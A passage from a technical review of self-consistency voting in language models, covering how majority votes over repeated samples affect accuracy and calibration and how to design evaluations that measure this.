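Repeated samples all come from the same probabilities, and on some questions those probabilities favour a wrong answer. On those questions, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer win the vote more often and brings its vote share closer to the model's probability of giving it. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a fact-checking test. For one claim, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the right verdict wins the vote 34% of the time with one sample, about 23% with ten and about 1% with 100. The wrong verdict's vote share approaches 56% as more samples are drawn.

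### Easy and hard questions in the same test

Chen and colleagues call a question hard if the model is more likely to give some wrong answer than the right one, and easy if the right answer is the most likely. With unlimited samples, voting gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong, in line with Mattei and Garreau's result for averaged predictions. Chen and colleagues were the first to analyse how the two kinds of question offset each other in voting over a language model's answers.

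Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. Adding two votes to an odd number n can change the winner only if the lead is a single vote. Let m = (n + 1)/2, the smallest majority. The wrong answer leads by one with probability C(n, m) pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵐ, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m votes out of n, and two right votes then reverse the result with probability p². The opposite reversal works the same way with p and 1 − p swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

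$$\text{accuracy}_{n+2} - \text{accuracy}_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^m\,(2p-1).$$

The change is positive on easy questions and negative on hard ones. It fades most slowly when p is near one half, because p(1 − p) is largest there. In a test with both kinds of question, the kind with p closer to one half therefore determines whether the curve rises or falls at large n.

The table uses two pairs of probabilities that Chen and colleagues simulated. In the first mixture, 60% of the questions are easy, with p = 0.85, and 40% are hard, with p = 0.4. In the second, 40% are easy, with p = 0.65, and 60% are hard, with p = 0.1. Each vote share has its own bin.

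| Samples n | Accuracy, first mixture | ECE, first mixture | Accuracy, second mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.670 | 0.330 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.123 | 0.304 |
| 5 | 0.711 | 0.084 | 0.311 |
| 15 | 0.685 | 0.136 | 0.355 |
| Sampling limit | 0.600 | 0.330 | 0.400 |

With more samples, accuracy in the first mixture rises as the vote settles on the right answer to the easy questions, then falls as it settles on the wrong answer to the hard ones. The ECE ends high because the winning answer has a vote share of 0.85 on easy questions, where it is always right, and 0.6 on hard ones, where it is always wrong. The vote share is therefore too low on the easy questions, as it was in the earlier example where every sample was right with probability 0.6, and much too high on the hard ones.

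Real tests show the same offset. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 500 claims from the fact-checking collection AVeriTeC, and its accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples from 2 to 1,000. When they split the claims into easy and hard, accuracy rose on the easy ones and fell on the hard ones.

### Voting on 198 science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) studied the same offset on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and tested them on the other 151.

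| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy, 1 sample | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Accuracy, 64 samples | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Accuracy on the 151 questions, 1 sample | 0.3182 | 0.2518 |
| Accuracy on the 151 questions, 64 samples | 0.3179 | 0.3046 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised total accuracy, which is possible because gains can be larger than losses. If a single sample is right with probability p, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most p and raise it by up to 1 − p, and p is usually below one half on a hard test. Qwen's largest loss on any question was 47 percentage points, and its largest gain was 66.

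The 95% interval for Qwen's 56.6% is 49.5% to 63.6%, so the data don't quite rule out that voting harmed slightly under half of the questions. Llama's figure is higher but less surprising, because its accuracy was barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

On the 151 confirmatory questions, Qwen's accuracy was practically the same with 64 samples as with one. The vote share had plenty of samples to settle, but it remained a poor guide to accuracy:

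| Vote share of the plurality answer | Qwen questions | Qwen right | Llama questions | Llama right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Llama's answers were right less often when at least three quarters of its samples agreed than when fewer than half did, though the high-agreement group has only 35 questions. Even if every vote share were at the bottom of its group's range, the top two groups alone would give an ECE of at least 0.16 for Qwen and 0.15 for Llama. With 64 samples, the standard error of a vote share is at most 0.06, so drawing more could remove little of this overconfidence.

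The probability of the final answer token doesn't reveal the model's uncertainty either. Bahuguna examined Qwen samples that disagreed with the plurality answer, using 69 questions held out from the exploratory work. The model typically favored the letter it gave over the next most likely letter by odds of more than 700 million to one. The reasoning before the letter appears to have already determined the answer, so samples probably differ because the model writes different reasoning. Across all the questions, large margins were somewhat more common for right answers than for wrong ones (82% against 76%), but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong samples of the same question.

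Bahuguna has corrected the paper twice. The original version said that two confidence measures failed because confidence does not track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this explanation in the second version because one of the measures averaged entropy over about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer. It therefore mostly measured how predictable the prose was. In the third version, Bahuguna withdrew three conclusions about a method for choosing the sample count. In a rerun with 20 random seeds, one had held for 8 seeds and the other two for 14 each. Bahuguna also disclosed that three questions from the original exploratory set were among the 151. The share of questions that voting harmed did not change between versions. The paper does not explain why agreement is such a poor guide on this test.

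### An audit with 50 samples per question

Larger models have this problem too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a school mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Each run had 50 sampled answers to one question.

Ding compared agreement with correctness using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59 in all 12 combinations of model, test and prompting condition, so agreement was some evidence of correctness in every case, but often weak evidence.

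The correlation was weakest for the largest model. In 77% of gpt-4.1's runs on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. gpt-4.1 had higher average agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82) but slightly lower accuracy (0.48 against 0.52). Its ECE was 0.41, which is too high for sampling error with 50 samples to explain.

The samples came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code. They did not record exact model versions or run times, and some of the questions appear ambiguous or have doubtful answer keys. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with recorded model versions and one fixed prompt, using 20 samples on 48 questions. Average agreement was again 0.89 and 0.82, while both models had an accuracy of 0.48. This makes it unlikely that the higher agreement resulted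 from how the participants collected their data, although 48 questions are too few to confirm the difference in calibration.

### How much agreement a fixed preference explains

Does strong agreement on a wrong answer need any explanation beyond the model's preference for that answer? Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this on Ding's data. For each run whose majority answer was wrong, they used the other runs of the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and kept the simulated runs that a wrong answer won. The fraction of agreement that the fixed preference reproduces is

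$$\phi = \frac{\text{mean vote share of wrong winners, simulated}}{\text{mean vote share of wrong winners, observed}}.$$

It was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME. Zhang and colleagues also sampled five open models themselves, using the same settings throughout and 32 votes per run. φ was about 1 for all ten pairs of model and test.

When the model and the prompt stay fixed, the samples are independent, so we would expect a φ of 1. The lower values for gpt-4.1 may come from the participants' different prompts. If half of the prompts lead the model to answer 7 and half lead it to answer 9, every run is nearly unanimous but the pooled preference looks evenly split. When Zhang and colleagues allowed preferences to vary between runs, their simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the agreement observed on AIME, more than enough to explain the gap. They can't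 separate this explanation from a real difference between the models, because the gpt-4.1 and open-model data came from different sampling procedures.

The decomposition also doesn't explain where the preferences come from. A misleading option, a common misconception in the training data and an error in the answer key would all look the same.

### The same weights with and without reasoning

The reasoning that a model writes before it answers may be one reason its samples repeat the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. This avoids comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, since the two usually also differ in size and training. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five tests,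 with eight samples per question in each mode.

The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two different wrong samples of the same question give the same answer. If a question has w wrong samples, of which w_a give answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{w_a(w_a-1)}{w(w-1)}.$$

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. If four of them say Saturn and two say Earth, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. If the six are split evenly among Saturn, Earth and Mars, it is only 0.20. The right answer has two votes in both cases, but it loses the vote in the first and ties in the second. Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples:

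| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times, although the comparisons aren't fully independent. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics tests with open answers. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 522 different answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, so there the wrong samples fell on fewer of the same options with reasoning on.

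With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, and the questions they still got wrong may be the ones where a particular wrong answer is especially likely. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions with at least two wrong samples both with reasoning on and with it off. The index was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. The tenth comparison, the large model on AMC, had only seven questions, so the jump from 0.163 to 0.594 in the table is unreliable.

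If errors are more concentrated on the same wrong answer, voting should correct fewer of them. This effect is hard to see in total accuracy because reasoning also makes errors rarer. The split among wrong answers matters mainly when fewer than half of the samples are right, which was the case for an average of 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and the others. When fewer than half of the samples were right, the right answer still won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference fits the theory, but there are too few such questions to rule out chance.

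Bahuguna left the cause open, and Althoubi proposes that it is error concentration. That can't be the whole cause, because Bahuguna's two models have no such reasoning mode and still agreed strongly on wrong answers.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

The extreme case is a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples per question and counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched its meaning. Semantic entropy separated right answers from other errors well (AUROC 0.88), but did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors (AUROC 0.46).

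An AUROC below 0.5 makes sense here because self-consistent errors always have a semantic entropy of zero. A right answer can at best tie with one, and it ranks as less certain if any of its samples differs in meaning. If ties count as half, the AUROC is half the share of right answers whose samples all agree, so an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that the samples agreed for about 92% of right answers.

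More samples would expose some of these errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, there is a 46% chance that 15 samples will all agree on it, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 will. However, as samples are added, the vote share would settle near 0.95, which is still far too high for a wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors are at least as common in larger models of the same kind, while other errors are rarer. Any method based on disagreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

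Stronger models can also repeat the same wrong answer across samples. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) drew five samples per Law School Admission Test (LSAT) question from eight reasoning models released by 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On a 77-question test published after the models' training data ended, Ku reports that the frontier models repeated their few errors in all five samples. GPT-5 got the same two questions wrong with and without voting.

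Ku's figures include some exceptions. Voting corrected two of Claude Opus 4's five errors on the 77 questions. Ku describes the wrong answers on 1,037 older questions as typically unanimous, but voting corrected 18 of the roughly 28 errors in GPT-5's first samples and introduced no new ones.

### What high agreement is still worth

Agreement remains useful evidence for most models on most tests. All of Ding's correlations were positive. In Althoubi's experiments, the AUROC of agreement was 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 for the two Qwen3 models and 0.80 to 0.90 on the other tests combined. The AUROC was slightly higher with reasoning off, as expected if reasoning makes errors more uniform.

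More accurate models also have fewer wrong answers to be overconfident in. After voting, GPT-5 was wrong on 1% of the older LSAT questions, so its repeated errors could add at most 0.01 to the ECE, even if all samples agreed on each wrong answer.

Confident errors are still common enough to matter on less familiar topics. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about finance, rewording each one without changing its meaning. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models answered about nine in ten correctly, and 60% of their errors came with at least 80% agreement across the rewordings, so about 6% of all answers were wrong with high agreement. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the figure is 37%, because 77% of runs had high agreement and 48% of those were wrong. The comparison is rough, since the tests and the kinds of agreement differ, but it fits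 the pattern that a more accurate model makes fewer confident errors even if it repeats most of the errors it makes.

### Changing the question

Drawing more samples from the same model and prompt can't show whether the prompt pushed the model towards an answer, but reordering the answer options can. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA Diamond questions, the accuracy of gpt-4.1-mini's majority answers fell from 0.50 to 0.29, though the intervals overlap. Across all three orders, gpt-4.1-mini chose the same option on only 35% of the questions, and gpt-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose the last option too rarely, whatever it contained, so part of the agreement among each model's samples came from the options' position rather than their content.

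Shuffling the answer options changed accuracy on the 1,037 LSAT questions by less than one percentage point for all eight models. Two small models switched between right and wrong on a quarter to a third of the questions, but about equally often in each direction. A model can therefore have no overall bias towards a position and still answer many individual questions unreliably.

Byerly (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, found that voting across samples can amplify errors caused by where information appears in a long text. The model generates every sample from the same text in the same order, so the samples share the error.

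Changing the prompt had mixed results. Ku compared three prompts (a bare question, detailed instructions with an expert role, and a request for only the answer letter) and found no significant difference in total accuracy on the larger LSAT set. In Ding's data, asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced the error rate among high-agreement answers on GPQA Diamond from 39% to 28%, and the ECE from 0.30 to 0.22.

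### Asking another model

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond questions. When gpt-4.1 and the Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong option:

| Model compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
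| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The numbers are small, and the difference for Opus could be due to chance. Still, agreement between two companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for medical questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. They tried repeated sampling on a few representative models, and it changed the average results by less than one percentage point. Votes among three different models were no more accurate than the best of the three, and all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions.

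A second model can also help detect errors without voting on the answer. Tan and colleagues improved detection of self-consistent errors by training a classifier on the internal activations of a second model as it processed the answer. The gain presumably depends on the second model not sharing the error.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, asked whether a helper model should be able to overrule the majority vote. Three open reasoning models each answered 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times. The helper then gave eight further answers, and if enough of them agreed on a different answer, it replaced the majority's. A stronger helper improved the weakest model's results, but the combination did worse than a vote among the helper's own answers. No combination clearly beat using the stronger model by itself.

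### Checking the answer

Ma and Zhang also tried overruling the vote with more reasoning samples from the same model and with programs that the model wrote and a computer ran. Eight more reasoning samples rarely changed the answer, as expected, since they came from the same distribution. The programs did better, correcting 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introducing none when at least six of eight had to agree on a different answer. Running a program adds an exact calculation, but the program can still solve the wrong problem.

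Selecting a different answer from the existing samples often can't correct a wrong vote, because in 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 samples contained the right answer. Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence helped little either. The weighted vote chose the same answer as an ordinary vote 98.5% of the time, and none of 280 combinations of method, model and test significantly beat the ordinary vote.

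A trained checker can pick out the right answer even when only a minority of the samples give it. Ku trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score reasoning against the official explanations of 209 LSAT questions, and used it to choose among five samples from the same base model. On the 77-question test, the first sample was right 51.9% of the time, the majority vote 55.8% and the checker's highest-scoring sample 63.6%. The checker beat the majority vote by only six questions, but its training on the official explanations gave it information that the votes did not contain.

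Supplying the missing facts had the largest effect. When Wind and colleagues added a clinician's short explanation to each radiology question, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. The share of answers that were wrong, clinically risky and given with high agreement fell from 8.0% to 1.6%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so these figures are an upper bound on the benefit. Automatic retrieval from a radiology reference site raised accuracy to 76.0% and reduced the risky, confident errors to 5.7%. A retrieval system that searched in several steps and wrote a report raised accuracy to 78.1% but left those errors at 8.0%.

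## How many samples are worth drawing, and how can the choice be tested?

Five to 20 answers per question are enough for most purposes, judging by where the curves flattened in the experiments on language models. The best number for a particular model depends on how evenly its answers split and how the confidence estimate will be used, so it is worth measuring if a few hundred marked questions are available.

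### Drawing subsets from one pool

The test starts with a large pool of answers, say 100 per question, from the same model with the same prompt and temperature. To find out how well ten answers would have done, the evaluator draws ten at random from each question's pool, finds the plurality answer and its vote share, and computes accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC over all the questions. Repeating this a few hundred times and averaging the results gives one point on each metric's curve against n, the number of samples. Every other value of n reuses the same pool. For Monte Carlo dropout, the pool holds the probabilities from each pass, and the evaluator averages the probabilities in each subset instead of counting votes.

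In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy in much this way. They sampled 30 answers per question and then drew 500 random sets of each size.

Each subset should be drawn from the pool without replacement. Ten answers drawn this way behave like ten fresh ones, but drawing with replacement can count the same answer twice, which inflates agreement. The largest n should also stay well below the size of the pool. At n = 100, every subset would be the whole pool, so the repeats would show no scatter, even though a second pool would give different results.

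Repeated samples measure only the randomness in the model's answers, and the choice of questions usually adds more uncertainty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger set and computes standard errors from one average score per question. Counting 500 questions with 100 answers each as 50,000 independent results would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Related questions also need to be grouped when computing the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error.

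ECE and AUROC have no per-question scores, so their confidence intervals come from resampling whole questions with replacement, each with its pool of sampled answers, and recomputing the curves. Using the same resampled questions at every n gives an interval for the change between, say, five and 20 answers. This pairing narrows the interval because a question that is hard at one sample count is usually hard at the other. If the scores at the two counts have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 90% lower than it would be with independent sets of questions.

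### Sampling error or a miscalibrated limit

If a score has the form "limit plus b/n", as the Brier score did in the earlier voting examples with two answers, two sample counts are enough to find the limit:

$$BS_\infty = \frac{n_2\,BS_{n_2} - n_1\,BS_{n_1}}{n_2 - n_1}$$

In the example where q had density 2q, the Brier score was 0.2000 with five samples and 0.1778 with 15. From these, the formula gives 0.167, the true limit. The same line predicts how much a larger n would lower the score before anyone draws the extra samples. Here b is 1/6, so going from ten samples to 20 lowers the score by 0.008, and going from 20 to 40 lowers it by 0.004. Siegert and colleagues derived a similar extrapolation of log loss for weather forecasters who want to know how many ensemble members they need to reach a target score.

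A Brier score of 0.167 doesn't show whether the limit is calibrated. For that, apply the formula to the overconfidence, meaning the mean vote share minus the accuracy:

| Earlier example | 5 samples | 15 samples | Extrapolated | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q with density 2q | 0.086 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.202 | 0.133 | 0.098 | 0.100 |

Both models look better with 15 samples than with 5, but only the first would become calibrated with more. The extrapolation is less reliable when the leading answers are equally likely, because the vote share's bias then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. For a 50–50 question, the expected shares at 10 and 20 samples extrapolate to 0.55 instead of 0.50. A sensible check is to fit the line without the result at the largest n and see whether the line predicts it.

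Recalibration gives a second test. Split the marked questions in half, use one half to fit a curve from vote share to accuracy, and apply it to the other half. Do this separately at each n. If the original and recalibrated Brier scores converge as n grows, the original error came from sampling. If a gap remains, the limit is miscalibrated. The recalibrated score also shows whether extra samples add information. These are the figures for the earlier dropout network with easy and hard questions, assuming enough marked questions for a perfect fit:

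| Passes n | ECE | Brier score | Recalibrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.158 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Sampling limit | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

Someone who looked only at ECE would choose one pass. Someone able to recalibrate would choose many.

*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error by measuring how much recalibration improves performance on held-out data. A badly fitted recalibration curve can only lower this estimate on average, so a clear improvement is good evidence of miscalibration, but a lack of improvement may just mean that the fit was poor.

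### Vote shares and bins

With n answers, a vote share can only be a multiple of 1/n. If the ECE is computed with ten equal-width bins, each bin holds one possible vote share at n = 10 and ten at n = 100. Errors in opposite directions that counted separately at n = 10 can fall in the same bin and cancel at n = 100, which lowers the ECE without any improvement in calibration.

The ECE can also depend on which bin a boundary value is assigned to. Suppose that with 20 samples, 100 questions have a vote share of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.65, and another 100 have a vote share of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. If the boundary value 0.60 belongs to the lower bin, both groups are in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.575, so the ECE is zero. If it belongs to the upper bin, the groups are separated and the ECE is 0.10.

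Confidence that a model states in words has the same problem. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly reported values such as 90, 95 and 100, and its ECE on the MMLU exam questions differed by up to about 13% depending on whether it was calculated with 10 or 20 bins.

One remedy is to put the bin boundaries at values that no vote share can take. At n = 5, 10 and 20, every share is a multiple of 0.05, so boundaries such as 0.475, 0.675 and 0.875 are safe. Bins with equal numbers of questions don't solve the problem, because many questions have exactly the same share. If the vote is unanimous on 60% of questions, six of ten bins contain only those questions, and splitting them at random just adds noise. The Brier score and the overconfidence don't use bins, so they are useful checks on the ECE.

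### ECE on small test sets

Chance gaps give even a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE, just as they inflate the calibration term of the Brier score, and they can again hide the gain from a larger n. Suppose N questions fall equally into B bins and the accuracy in each is close to a. The chance gap in a bin has a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)B/N), and the average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

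$$E[ECE] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)B}{\pi N}}.$$

For a = 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model would have these values:

| Questions N | ECE, 3 bins | ECE, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.116 |
| 500 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.026 |

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated predictions that matched the statistics of real image classifiers and found that the bias was worst for well-calibrated models. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a true calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. They measured error as the root of the average squared gap, so the thresholds for ordinary ECE may differ somewhat.

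The bias is smaller when the model is far from calibrated. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the average ECE of random subsets of a 771-question set was 0.263 with 50 questions, 0.252 with 100 and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 is too low because the subsets of 500 overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend two alternatives, the correction by Ferro and Fricker and a method called the sweep. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that a correction like Ferro and Fricker's needs a number of examples proportional to √B, rather than B for the uncorrected estimate. The sweep uses bins of equal size and adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. With the sweep, Roelofs and colleagues identified the best recalibration method for seven of ten image models, compared with three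 for ordinary ECE. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

The sweep is risky for vote shares because it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. In Bahuguna's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right less often at vote shares between 0.50 and 0.75 than at lower ones. In such a case, the sweep could stop at one or two bins and miss much of the error.

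According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the total bias shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test questions, even at the best bin count, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) includes results that set the number of bins to the cube root of the number of questions, rounded down, which gives seven bins for 500 questions.

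### One answer or the model's chance of success

So far, calibration has meant that confidence matches how often the chosen answer is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models: From Response to Capability* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates this from a second target, the model's expected accuracy μ, which is the chance that a newly sampled answer to the question would be right.

Suppose a model answers "Jupiter" 60% of the time and Jupiter is correct. Its expected accuracy μ is 0.6, so a vote share of 0.6 is a perfect estimate of μ. It is too low as confidence in the plurality answer, because "Jupiter" is certain to be right. The severe underconfidence in the earlier example, where every sample was right with probability 0.6, therefore disappears if μ is the target. If the plurality answer has the same 60% share but is wrong, μ is at most 0.4 and the vote share is too high for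 both targets.

Expected accuracy suits decisions that come before an answer exists, such as which model should receive a question or how many attempts to pay for. If s is a confidence fixed before the answer and r is 1 when a single sampled answer is right, the two Brier scores differ by the randomness of the answer:

$$E\big[(s-r)^2\big] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

With s = μ = 0.6, the score against single answers is 0.24, and the score against expected accuracy is zero.

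Nobody can observe μ directly, so Yang and colleagues estimated it by sampling 100 answers per question and taking the fraction that were correct, μ̂. The standard error of this estimate is at most 0.05. To test whether 100 was enough, they took pools of 200 answers and drew 1,000 random subsets at each size from 10 to 190. For most combinations of model and question set, the Brier scores and the ranking of confidence methods were stable by 100 answers, and often sooner.

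The remaining noise in μ̂ adds μ(1−μ)/k to the Brier score on average, where k is the number of evaluation samples. Yang and colleagues remove it with

$$(s-\hat\mu)^2 - \frac{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{k-1}.$$

The correction is 0.002 if 70 of 100 answers are right, and 0.023 if 7 of 10 are. It has the same form as the weather forecasters' correction, but it removes noise from the target instead of the forecast. On a given question, it subtracts the same amount from every method's score, so it can't change how the methods rank.

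The confidence and μ must be estimated from separate samples. If the same ten answers are used for both and the plurality answer is right, the vote share equals μ̂ exactly, so the error appears to be zero. In the subset test, μ can be estimated from the answers remaining in the pool.

Yang and colleagues also compared vote shares from 5, 10 and 20 answers. On TriviaQA, the Brier score against μ fell from 0.123 to 0.112 to 0.105 for Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but rose from 0.127 to 0.138 to 0.141 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. If each question had one right answer and the counting were perfect, the expected score at any finite n could not be lower than its limit as n grows. The rise therefore suggests that the counting put differently worded right answers into separate groups, so the vote share was settling below μ.

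### Dividing 10,000 calls

Suppose someone can afford 10,000 model calls for a test. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, worked out how to divide such a budget when the aim is to estimate the model's average disagreement with its own favourite answer. With two possible answers this is the average of min(p, 1−p), or one minus the limiting vote share. For m questions with n answers each, the expected squared error is at most

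$$\frac{1}{8m} + \frac{1}{\pi n} + \frac{1}{2mn}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions, the second from the bias of small samples and the third from their scatter. With a total budget of B = mn calls, the third term is fixed, and the other two have the smallest sum when they are equal:

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\pi B}{8}}, \qquad n = \sqrt{\frac{8B}{\pi}}$$

For 10,000 calls, this gives about 63 questions with 158 answers each. Each question gets so many answers because adding questions doesn't average out a bias that pushes every vote share upwards.

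That division is poor for measuring calibration, which needs many marked questions. The table compares it with three others. The accuracy column follows Miller's example, in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between zero and one. The vote-share column shows the average excess on a 50–50 question, which is the worst case when there are two possible answers. The last column uses the earlier ECE formula with an accuracy of 0.7.

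| Questions | Answers each | Standard error of single-answer accuracy | Excess vote share | ECE of a calibrated model, 3 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 158 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.123 | 0.020 |

For a subset test with 10,000 calls, 500 questions with 20 answers each is a reasonable compromise. A mixed design is probably better. It uses 8,000 calls to draw 20 answers to each of 400 questions, and the other 2,000 to draw 50 more answers to each of 40 of those questions, chosen at random. The full set can then be used to measure calibration, and the 40 questions with extra answers to check the extrapolation to the limit.

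Extra answers to the same question have a limited effect on the accuracy estimate itself. In Miller's example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, similarly recommends adding more questions, and using at least three phrasings of each, before repeating the same prompt. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), repeating one prompt three times produced 95% intervals that covered the true value only 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets, because the intervals ignored the effect of wording.

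The number of repeats can also vary between questions. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, kept sampling only where estimates were still uncertain, which cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs in a 200-question test without changing the overall conclusions. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used disagreement between repeats to narrow intervals on coding tasks. With the same number of outputs (1,100), the median interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling. Both methods estimate average scores, so neither result shows that calibration curves could be estimated reliably with the same reduction in samples.

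### Spreading the temperature

One can vary the temperature between answers instead of drawing more of them. In *Monte Carlo Temperature*, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) generated five answers per question, one each at temperatures of 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. The method requires no extra model calls and no marked questions for tuning. They tested it with several uncertainty measures on four models and four question sets.

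The best single temperature differed between models and tasks, so the reference was the best one for each combination, chosen after seeing the results. Spreading samples across temperatures fell short of this reference by 3.77% on average, compared with 5.34% for the single temperature that worked best elsewhere and 5.85% for a randomly chosen one. Spreading beat the temperature that worked best elsewhere in 63% of comparisons and the randomly chosen one in 72%. All of these comparisons used AUROC and other ranking scores, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

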